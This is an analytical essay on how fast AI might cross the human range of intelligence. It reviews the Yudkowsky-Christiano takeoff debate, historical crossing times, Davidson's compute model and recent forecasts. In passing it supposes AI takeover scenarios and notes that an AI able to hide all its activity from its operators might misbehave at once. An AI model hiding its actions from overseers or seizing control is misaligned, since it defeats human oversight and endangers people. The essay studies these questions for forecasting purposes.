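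For the third step, Yudkowsky used an analogy from Go, where a group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one adjacent empty point, called a liberty. He thought AI had many liberties, meaning ways to move past human level. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2002 chip could carry out billions of steps a second. AIs might pass skills to one another directly, without teaching them. They can also add hardware. Over five million years, the human line's prefrontal brain capacity grew about sixfold relative to other primates. When Yudkowsky wrote, computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, so a sixfold gain took less than four years.

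He accepted that some basic limit might rule out any mind more intelligent than ours. But he saw no evidence of one, and found it hard to believe that the limit would fall exactly at the intelligence of the first species to produce computer scientists.

### What the argument rules out

The argument is persuasive against a long halt at human level, but it doesn't show that AI will pass through that level quickly. An AI with one open route to improvement may move along it very slowly. In the slow takeoff described in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, machines take seventy years to get from the "village idiot" to Einstein but never stop at human level, so the scenario doesn't require progress to halt there by coincidence.

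Progress on some real tasks has a similar shape. On tasks such as image recognition, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), AI's error rate tends to fall exponentially while the human error rate stays the same. AI's error rate eventually falls below the human rate, but it neither levels off nor drops suddenly at that point.

The argument also allows for AI to stay below human level for a long time. It would be odd for AI to get stuck at exactly human level, because that is only one level among many, but it could get stuck at any of the many levels below if a needed idea were missing. Yudkowsky agreed, which is why he thought AI could remain infrahuman for a long time.

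Yudkowsky's final wording goes beyond what the coincidence argument supports. He concluded that there were no grounds for expecting AI to spend an extended period in the human *range* of intelligence, but the argument is about whether progress would halt at a particular point. The time AI needs to cross a range depends on the range's width and the speed of progress, and the argument establishes neither. Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect fast progress, including faster hardware and self-improvement, but he admitted that he could not tell how fast it would be even after self-improvement became open-ended. The lack of a reason to expect a slow crossing is also not evidence that the crossing will be fast.

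He had a better case against human-*equivalent* AI, since a machine is very unlikely to have a human balance of abilities. But uneven abilities can lengthen the passage through human level. Suppose AI takes two years to cross the human range in each of ten abilities, and enters that range in the last ability 20 years after the first. No machine has a human balance of abilities, and no ability stays near human level for more than two years, but AI still takes 22 years to go from being worse than people at all ten to being better at all ten.

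### Do human data set a ceiling?

In his fourth step, Yudkowsky assumes that no common cause could block every route at human level. He was thinking of an AI designed by programmers. Today's leading models learn mostly from things people have written, drawn or judged, and this reliance on human data might be such a cause. A model that learns by imitating people seems to have nothing more to learn once it imitates them perfectly. Making it bigger or using more chips would then bring it closer to human performance but not past it, so it would be no coincidence that both routes stopped there.

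Go is a clear counterexample. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020), DeepMind revealed a new version that October which had learned only by playing against itself, and which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can learn from wins and losses without seeing any human games. A proof checker can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics, and automatic tests can provide it for much of programming.

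A machine can outperform individual people even when people set the standard it is judged by. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes software that looks for an eye disease in photographs. Researchers usually decide the right answer by pooling the opinions of several experts, which removes many of the mistakes that individual experts make. Judged this way, 14 eye doctors caught 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. In 2016, an algorithm from Google caught 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy patients, so it missed far fewer cases than a typical expert but raised slightly more false alarms.

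A ceiling is most plausible where human opinion is the only guide and the experts share the same blind spots. Judging which research idea deserves a year of work is fairly close to this, because the results that show whether the judgement was good arrive slowly. A model might quickly approach the judgement of a good researcher by learning from what researchers have written, then improve much more slowly as results come in. That would keep AI near human level for longer in one of the abilities it most needs for improving AI, though it would not stop progress.

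A shortage of data could also slow progress. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expected language models to become short of data fairly soon. This slowdown could come at any level, and there is no particular reason for that level to be human. Some apparent ceilings come from errors in the test itself. If 3% of the images in a test are mislabeled, a perfect system will appear to get 3% of them wrong, and scores will flatten even if systems are still improving.

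### From chimpanzee to human

Human evolution provides another reason to expect rapid progress. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and still have similar brains, but only humans build reactors and rockets. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky put chimpanzees at 95% or more of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of human impact. Because natural selection can't have added very many genes in the time available, he inferred that a fairly small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's problems had made it able to solve a vast number of others. If so, AI developers might also get a much more general system by making a modest change to a weak one.

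This argument bears mainly on the range just below human level, because the evolutionary jump started well below human level and ended at it. An AI that made a similar jump would skip most of the high-infrahuman range. The comparison includes no second jump from human level to something far beyond it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects that chimpanzees did not evolve to design technology, do science or accumulate culture, and that their ability in these areas is mostly a by-product of other abilities. Simple changes might have made them much better at science while doing little to help an individual chimpanzee survive. In his view, traits change gradually under selection but can otherwise change very quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to grow fairly smoothly.

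Ngo splits this objection into two claims and doubts both. His very rough estimates were 50% that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that AI developers will keep finding all the simple and powerful changes to their systems. The second doubt has some historical support, since AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo adds that most of a system's abilities now come from training rather than detailed human design, so developers may not notice what is missing. If they find a missing idea only after years of growth in computing power, it could have a much bigger effect than if they had found it earlier.

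Culture may also have become useful quite suddenly. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully individuals copy each other's skills. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and then passes it on to one other individual. By the same formula as for chains of improvements, with *p* in place of *k*, an average of 1/(1 − *p*) individuals have the skill before it dies out, which is 10 at *p* = 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. A species that slowly became better at copying could therefore go from losing most of its discoveries to keeping them long enough to improve on them. The large gain would then come from a gradual change in copying ability, even though evolution had been selecting for that ability all along.

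Culture also accounts for much of the present gap between humans and chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky's example of weak self-improvement implies. A person who grew up without culture would not get far towards building a rocket. Current AI models absorb a great deal of human culture in training, so they may already have gained much of the benefit it brought our ancestors. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, which may give AI an advantage our ancestors never had. In the formula, *p* is 1, and the copies need never lose what the original learned. How much this speeds up AI research depends on how often the models discover something worth copying.

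The step from chimpanzee to human is good evidence that a small change in design can sometimes have enormous effects, but it is poor evidence about how many years AI would take to cross the human range. The biological change took millions of years, and people then needed tens of thousands more to build a nuclear reactor.

### Is general intelligence all-or-nothing?

Yudkowsky explains the jump by proposing that general intelligence has a "core" that lets a mind deal with whole new fields at once. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else. Humans managed it with brains that had evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. He also notes that no other primate can drive a car, even with ten times a human driver's accident rate. If general intelligence is all-or-nothing in this way, the high-infrahuman range is almost empty, because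 a system would be nearly useless until it had the core and far more capable soon afterwards.

But Yudkowsky did not claim that all AI had to develop like this. In the same debate, he said that the language model GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing program, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". They had less depth than a chimpanzee but covered a wide range of text or games because they had learned from so much data. He thought developers might still come across the deeper core before shallow systems had much effect on the economy. He also allowed for degrees of general intelligence in his 2002 chapter, in which a successful AI project starts with a primitive general intelligence, perhaps a "complete but imbecilic mind", and makes it more complex over time.

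Systems of the shallow kind can now write working software, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games without instructions, but they still make mistakes that few competent people would make. This is strong evidence against a strict all-or-nothing view, on which a system that is only partly general should be of little use. Ngo argues that AI would differ from animals here because people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to be good enough at everything it needs to survive. An AI that can do 80% of a job is valuable if someone else does the rest.

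A more limited version of the view is still plausible, because some work succeeds only if every part of it does. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of such projects on its own. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Its ability to work without help therefore seems to appear suddenly, even though its reliability at each step improves gradually. The system would be useful long before that if people checked its work and corrected its mistakes, so there would still be useful systems in the high-infrahuman range, but the move from that range to human level could be abrupt.

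There could still be a deeper core that developers haven't found. Progress so far shows only that either AI can become very useful without it or current systems already have more of it than Yudkowsky expected.

### How wide is the human range?

The human range might also be so narrow that AI would cross it quickly at any reasonable pace of progress. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out this argument before rejecting it. The brains of the slowest and sharpest people are almost identical in design, so getting from one to the other should take very little engineering. AI would then cross the gap in a moment rather than spend years being "employable but cognitively limited". A well-known diagram of Yudkowsky's makes the same point by placing the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side and the chimpanzee much further away.

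The weak step is the inference from similar design to similar performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* attributes much of the variation among humans to harmful mutations. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many of them impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. In an extreme case, a brain-dead person may have almost the same brain structure as a living one, but it doesn't follow that engineers who had matched the first would soon match the second.

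This leaves open how wide the range is. If people would vary anyway, neither the similarity of their brains nor the differences in their performance is much evidence of how much effort it takes to improve an AI.

Measurements mostly suggest that human performance varies widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that in many fields the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best.

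Comparisons with other animals are harder to interpret. A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* gives figures from a 1960s learning experiment, apparently the number of trials needed to learn a task. Chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimpanzees, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps are about the same size. The gap among humans is larger when measured as a ratio, since the best humans were 5.5 times as fast as the children, who were only 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees. Neither comparison supports the diagram, but this is one old experiment, and part of the human gap is probably due to age.

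In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the narrow-range argument with evidence that computers had taken decades to cross the human range. One explanation he considered was that people vary widely only on tasks their brains did not evolve for, such as multiplying long numbers. But driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains did evolve for, and his impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. He was writing before driverless taxis were in regular commercial service.

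Training is probably a better explanation for much of the spread in skill at games. A chess champion has studied for years, while a beginner has just learned the rules. If both had trained equally hard, the gap would be much smaller. Yudkowsky's diagram is about differences between minds, so the gap between a novice and a champion is not a fair test of it. AI Impacts also thinks general intelligence may behave differently from skill at games, because training may matter less for it.

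Language models provide a rougher test, though nobody can place them on the diagram with much confidence. Suppose GPT-2 (2019) was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) at least matched the village idiot. That step took four years, so if the step from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny by comparison, a model as intelligent as Einstein should have followed within months. More than three years after GPT-4, the best models surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but it is still unclear whether they can match good researchers at choosing what to work on. The human range seems wider than the diagram shows, at least for AI developed in this way.

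### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts avoided some of these difficulties by looking for when machines reached different levels of human performance. In most of the cases it studied, machines took decades to cross the human range.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, about 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best human, 1994 | About 38 years |
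| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below an expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 years |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The early dates are the least reliable. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace found no transparent sources for the ratings of the first programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, whose accounts of the events disagree. The draughts program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, and won the title because Tinsley fell ill and withdrew. In other cases the lower date is missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that researchers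 test some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed beginners.

The eye disease case is the most relevant to a long stay just below human level, because the software started there. The first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases, more than the average eye doctor, but correctly cleared only 83.5% of healthy patients. Over the next twenty years, several others did well on one measure and badly on the other. Johnson says the software took about ten years to cross the human range, but Google's algorithm came twenty years after the first.

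ImageNet shows how quickly AI can cross once it has an effective method. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the lower level is the median of five untrained people, who got 19% of the images wrong with five guesses at each. The upper level is the better of two trained people, who got 5.1% wrong. This is a thin basis for defining the human range. AI's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, so it halved about every 1.7 years. If errors halve every *h* years, and a beginner makes *q* times as many as an expert, the time needed to cross from one level to the other is:

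crossing time = *h* × log₂ *q*

Here *q* is 19/5.1, or about 3.7, which is 1.9 halvings. The formula gives about 3.2 years, close to the observed time, and shows why a crossing can be quick without sudden acceleration. The pace was already high when AI entered the human range, and the range was less than two halvings wide.

How long a crossing takes also depends on whether it is measured from the start of the whole field or from the start of the project that finally succeeded. In StarCraft, the field took two decades to reach a professional level, but the DeepMind project that produced AlphaStar took about two years. Korzekwa (2020) thinks programmers could write a program able to beat a new player as soon as the 1998 version came out. DeepMind announced its project only in November 2016. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*,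 on 3 November 2018 a DeepMind researcher showed videos of AlphaStar learning to beat the game's hardest built-in opponents, and said it was too early for people to play against it. On 12 December, it beat a professional in five straight games. In October 2019, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* reported that it could defeat 99.8% of human players.

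ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. With GPT-6 Astra, AI may have crossed much of the range of first-time human players' performance within six months of the benchmark's release, though developers had time to study the format.

When a single project moves quickly from below human level to above it, its high-infrahuman versions may never be used. A program that learns Go by playing itself starts with random moves and passes every human level during training, so nobody needs to use it while it is a mediocre player. If a new training method did the same for AI research, the first version anyone used might already be better at that research than its builders. General models have mostly improved from one release to the next, and people have used each release, which is more like the history of chess programs.

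Most of the slow cases are board games, and AI Impacts warns that other fields may be different. Past crossing times would also be a poor guide if AI were driving its own improvement. But the formula still gives a rough idea of how fast AI would have to improve to cross the human range quickly. If the best AI researchers are ten times as productive as the least productive, as in the laboratories Shockley studied, the range between them is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings. An AI whose research productivity doubled every four months would cross it in about 13 months, and one whose productivity doubled every two years would take more than six and a half years.

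## The argument that weaker systems will come first and change the world

Infrahuman AI could change the world for many years, even if AI then crosses the human range in only a year or two. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that this early change is likely, because very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and people will pay for the weaker systems and put them to work.

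### Christiano's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. A worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will probably build it first.
2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. That effect would be worth a great deal of money, so companies and governments would invest in the weaker AI and deploy it.

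Christiano applies this argument to both self-improvement and investment. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself, which is roughly what a high-infrahuman system is, will come before one that is excellent at it. Similarly, if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one able to transform the world but not take it over, and then made enormous profits for those six months.

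He does not expect the final stage to be slow. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a conversation from September 2021, he supposes that AI's output doubles about once a year while people do the research. AI takes over the research when it can improve itself about as fast as people were improving it. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on, which adds up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). He thinks AI would overtake human researchers when it takes about a year to double its own abilities, before it could do so in ten seconds.

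Christiano thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He is not certain AI will follow it. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### A test based on world output

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

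The test is stricter than the word "slow" suggests, because a slow takeoff requires several years of extraordinary growth in a row. Suppose growth is 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100% in successive years. Output grows by only 52% in the four years before the last one, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though 30% growth would be far higher than the world economy has ever had.

The word "slow" is also misleading because AI has larger effects sooner in Christiano's slow takeoff than in a fast one. Weaker systems are already transforming the economy at a time when, in a fast takeoff, they would still be making little difference. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that this comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. Counting from 2021, the large effects they expect might come later as well.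 Both descriptions are correct, but the first counts back from superintelligence and the second counts forward from 2021.

The test barely applies to Yudkowsky's own forecast. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth in between. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as a doubling of world output, and on that basis he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

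### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky accepts that every advanced AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which currency came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is his main example from nature.

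A small shortfall in ability can also completely change how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it, whereas one that can hide everything may misbehave immediately.

Christiano answered that such leaps mostly happen where few people have been trying. A single project may suddenly start working when its programmers learn a trick, but the leading projects in a lucrative field have already used the easy tricks. A new invention is usually too weak to matter much at first, and by the time it matters, an industry has formed around it and is improving it in small steps. He thought deep learning was already at that stage.

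They tested this on Go. According to Christiano, programs had improved by about one "stone" (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. He first put DeepMind's AlphaZero five or six years ahead of that trend, then revised this to about ten during the conversation. He attributed the leap to a large laboratory entering a field that had mostly consisted of individual programmers. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the unit afterwards to make progress look smooth, but Christiano replied that the trend came from a graph made in 2014.

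A ten-year leap is large, and it is awkward for Christiano that his estimate doubled when he looked more closely. His explanation is still good, and if it is right, leaps should become rarer as spending on AI grows. The atomic bomb fits this explanation less well. Christiano notes that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, but he also estimates that it was only a couple of percent of American spending on munitions. A government can therefore spend heavily on weapons and still get its most important one from a small part of the budget.

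### How long "before" might be

Yudkowsky also accepts that a mediocre self-improver will come before an excellent one, but he thinks it might come only a month or an hour before. As with Fermi's pile, a tiny change in design could separate an AI whose self-improvement stalls from one with runaway self-improvement. He adds that people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution.

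Christiano answered by imagining a graph of how long each successive AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needed two years would exist about 13 years before people could build one that needed two hours. The slower AI would therefore reach superintelligence first, and the two-hour takeoff would never happen.

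Ajeya Cotra, who also took part, said the two disagreed about how long an AI system would need to improve itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that some systems, including GPT-3, would never reach it, however long they ran. Above some level of ability, a system could reach it in a finite time. Christiano expected that time to be long at first and to fall steadily as systems became more capable, while Yudkowsky expected it to be short from the start.

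The graph assumes much of what Christiano wants to prove. If *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, rises slowly past 1, the first self-sustaining AI will improve slowly and he is right. But if one new idea takes *k* from 0.5 to 2, a slow version may never exist. New training runs take months, which favours Christiano's answer for systems like today's, but less so for an AI that could improve by rewriting its own software.

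Cotra also noticed that the two were closer on timing than they sounded. Yudkowsky thought the transition from subhuman to superhuman AI could take from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought a couple of years likely. Much of their disagreement was about what earlier AI systems would do to the world.

### Regulation and slow deployment

Yudkowsky expected those effects to be small, because getting permission is the main obstacle in much of the economy. A laboratory can design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval take far longer, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. AI cannot build houses where building them is illegal. A self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is nearly worthless in existing cities, though a new city designed around such cars might profit from them. He therefore thought a prototype AI could end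 the world before regulators approved its use in cars.

Christiano replied that houses and medicine are poor examples because rapid growth would start elsewhere, in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, semiconductors and everything that goes into a data centre. He expected some countries to hold these back, but thought it unlikely that all of them would. Cotra gave the example of Google, which already used machine learning to share work among its AI chips and needed no outside approval to do so. She expected that using AI in research, chip design and logistics would not need outside approval either.

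This answer is convincing for AI R&D, where a laboratory can use its own systems. It defends the output test less well, because AI could transform the industries that matter most to takeoff while the rest of the economy barely changed. Yudkowsky imagined world output rising by only 10% because the production of computing power, at 2.5% of the total, had quadrupled. He said this would start to sound like part of his own story. Christiano expected the hardware and software industries to reach 10% to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

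### A prototype outside the main industry

Even if companies deploy one kind of AI everywhere, a different kind could overtake it. Yudkowsky pictured a trillion-dollar AI industry with a "weird prototype off to one side", much as the Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for very little of the world's spending on vehicles. Someone might put a billion dollars into a neglected method before anyone else had put in a hundred million. Heavy investment prevents such surprises only where projects are close enough to overlap, and Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from the gaps between them.

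Christiano did not believe that a prototype would go straight from useless to world-changing. He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time one could appear, and thought a method that helped with general problem-solving would also help with the tasks they were already being paid for. He also argued that if prototypes could make that jump, some should already have gone straight from useless to earning a hundred billion dollars a year. Yudkowsky did not expect to see this beforehand because he thought regulation would prevent it. This made his view consistent, but left him with few predictions that anyone could check before world-changing AI arrived.

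Christiano said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total past spending on AI research were about $100 billion and a trillion dollars were then spent in a single year. With such a sudden increase in spending, a new method could go from weak to powerful before anyone had time to use the versions in between.

### Davidson's model of the passage

Neither of them had estimated in detail how long the passage would take. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, published such an estimate in Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The report estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. AI at the 20% level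 could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computation an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thinks anything from ten times to 100 million times is plausible.

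The evidence for this distance is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might be enough, which would make the distance about 90,000-fold. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only about a hundredfold. He warns that the second comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. An AI with a few great strengths could do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

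The speed depends on spending, chips and algorithms, and Davidson estimates the duration in stages:

1. With human investment alone, effective compute grows about threefold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap then takes about 8 years.
2. A more careful treatment of investment, with more of its bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.
3. Adding the help that AI gives to research and to the economy cuts it to about 5 years.
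4. Running the model 10,000 times with different inputs gives a median of about 3 years.

The third stage depends on how much partial automation helps. If AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks, output in the model rises by a factor between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. At *x* = 0.5 this is between 2 and 8. The lower figure is the most that Amdahl's law allows. Output can exceed that limit in the model because abundant AI work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on others. If Newman is right that good work in one job cannot offset delays in another, the lower figure is the better estimate, which implies a longer passage.

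The result also depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train an AI that can do everything. Davidson's main run has a median requirement of 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and he also tried a median of about 10³¹. The table gives the duration in years, both for the whole economy and for the tasks of improving AI software and hardware.

| Percentile | Economy, 10³⁶ | R&D, 10³⁶ | Economy, 10³¹ | R&D, 10³¹ |
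|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

A lower requirement shortens the passage in two ways. It limits the size of the gap, since 20% automation must itself need more compute than today's largest training runs use. It also means the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips when the passage begins, so developers can make training runs much larger just by using more of those chips.

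The passage takes longer for R&D because it starts earlier. Davidson expects that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it will be able to do 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI R&D, which would speed up that work by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. People would still contribute most of the improvement. The high-infrahuman stage therefore takes up only part of the passage and, on the median figures, could be over in a year or two.

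Davidson calls several parts of the model crude. It assumes that more computing power always brings more ability, and it leaves out data and delays in deployment. His personal estimate keeps the median at three years for the whole economy but widens the range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He gives about a 6% chance to a sudden jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He expects the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year.

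These results support part of each side's case. Progress in the model is continuous, as Christiano expects, but so fast that *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the steep face of Mount Everest. The model's median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. Interpolating between these figures puts the world near the borderline of Christiano's test. Davidson thinks the growth figures are too high, because real companies need time to adopt AI. If AI does what its users intend, he expects it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%. On that estimate, AI could reach full ability before the economy showed much sign of it, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected.

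### The brain in a box

Davidson assumes in his model that developers reach full automation by improving current methods. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects them to get there with a different method. In the first of his *Foom & Doom* posts (2025), he defends the old scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group builds a superintelligence with modest computing power and little warning.

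Byrnes expects no useful intermediate stage from a system that has to work everything out for itself. Language models imitate what people have written, so they pick up useful human skills early, while they are still weak in other ways. A system without that head start would seem irrelevant until it was good at working things out in general, and by then it would be close to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of 30 could do that in a year or less.

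This provides a mechanism for Yudkowsky's prototype. Self-taught Go programs are a small precedent, since nobody needed their mediocre versions. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, while a system learning to do research would have to get its feedback from slow experiments, which would give its makers more time to notice and use the weaker versions.

Christiano's 2021 answers also apply to Byrnes's scenario. A method this powerful should have a cruder, slower predecessor that is still commercially valuable, and with so many well-funded laboratories looking for new methods, one of them would probably find the predecessor first. That makes a secret basement project less likely, but it might not lengthen the time between a weak version and a strong one. Competition could shorten that time, because a laboratory that saw promising early results could give the method a thousand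 times more computing power within weeks.

Even if the new method's own infrahuman stage lasted only weeks, infrahuman language models would already have been writing software and helping with research for years, and might have helped to find the method. Part of Christiano's conclusion would then be true, since weaker AI would have come first and changed a great deal. But experience with those systems might be a poor guide to the one that overtook them.

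### What has happened since 2021

Coding assistants have developed as Christiano described. In 2021 he considered OpenAI's Codex, an early assistant, too weak to be useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Assistants then improved from one release to the next, and programmers adopted them widely while the tools still made obvious mistakes.

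Christiano was right that revenue from AI coding tools would grow, but far too cautious about how fast. He suggested that revenue from Codex might quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double every year. Even starting from $10 million, five doublings would bring it to only $320 million a year, which the leading coding tools had passed by 2025. Investment in AI has risen to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as he expected.

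He wrongly predicted that competitors would erode the lead and high prices of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, and that it would fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Instead it became the most valuable company in the world. His argument depends on competition to stop anyone from staying far ahead in a field full of money, and for years competition did not stop Nvidia, though one company's profits are not enough to settle the larger question.

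The clearest forecasts were about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% for 2025. He settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the contest's hardest problem after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. His median guess was that in five years AI would solve only about 10% of most kinds of problem considered for the contest.

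At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a system that scored 35, enough for gold. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast about the medal was therefore the better one, but the harder condition was not met at that contest.

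One result like this should change anyone's view only slightly. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and if an event happens that one forecaster put at 16% and the other at 8%, it favours the first by two to one. Christiano had worked out beforehand how strong the evidence from eight such bets would be if he gave each event 4% and Yudkowsky gave each 12%. If none of the events happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by about two to one, and if one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.5 to one.

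The medal is also better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether weaker systems come first. Christiano had said that it could come well before any massive economic effect, and a near miss came a year earlier. In both mathematics and programming, weaker systems did come first, but strong ones followed sooner than he expected. That fits Davidson's picture of continuous but rapid progress better than it fits a sudden jump with no precursors.

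Growth in world output is not yet much evidence for either Yudkowsky's view or Christiano's. Output still grows by about 3% a year, as Yudkowsky expected it to until very late, but Christiano's forecast was about the years just before explosive growth, and nobody knows whether those years have begun. By his test, a takeoff is slow only if growth averages about 19% a year for four years before it becomes explosive.

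## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

World output is a late and indirect sign of AI progress. Whether today's systems are high-infrahuman depends on who contributes most of the improvement, so how laboratories build their models is better evidence. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own use of AI in research, and outside researchers checked some of the claims.

### Time horizons

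METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. It times people completing a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of tasks.

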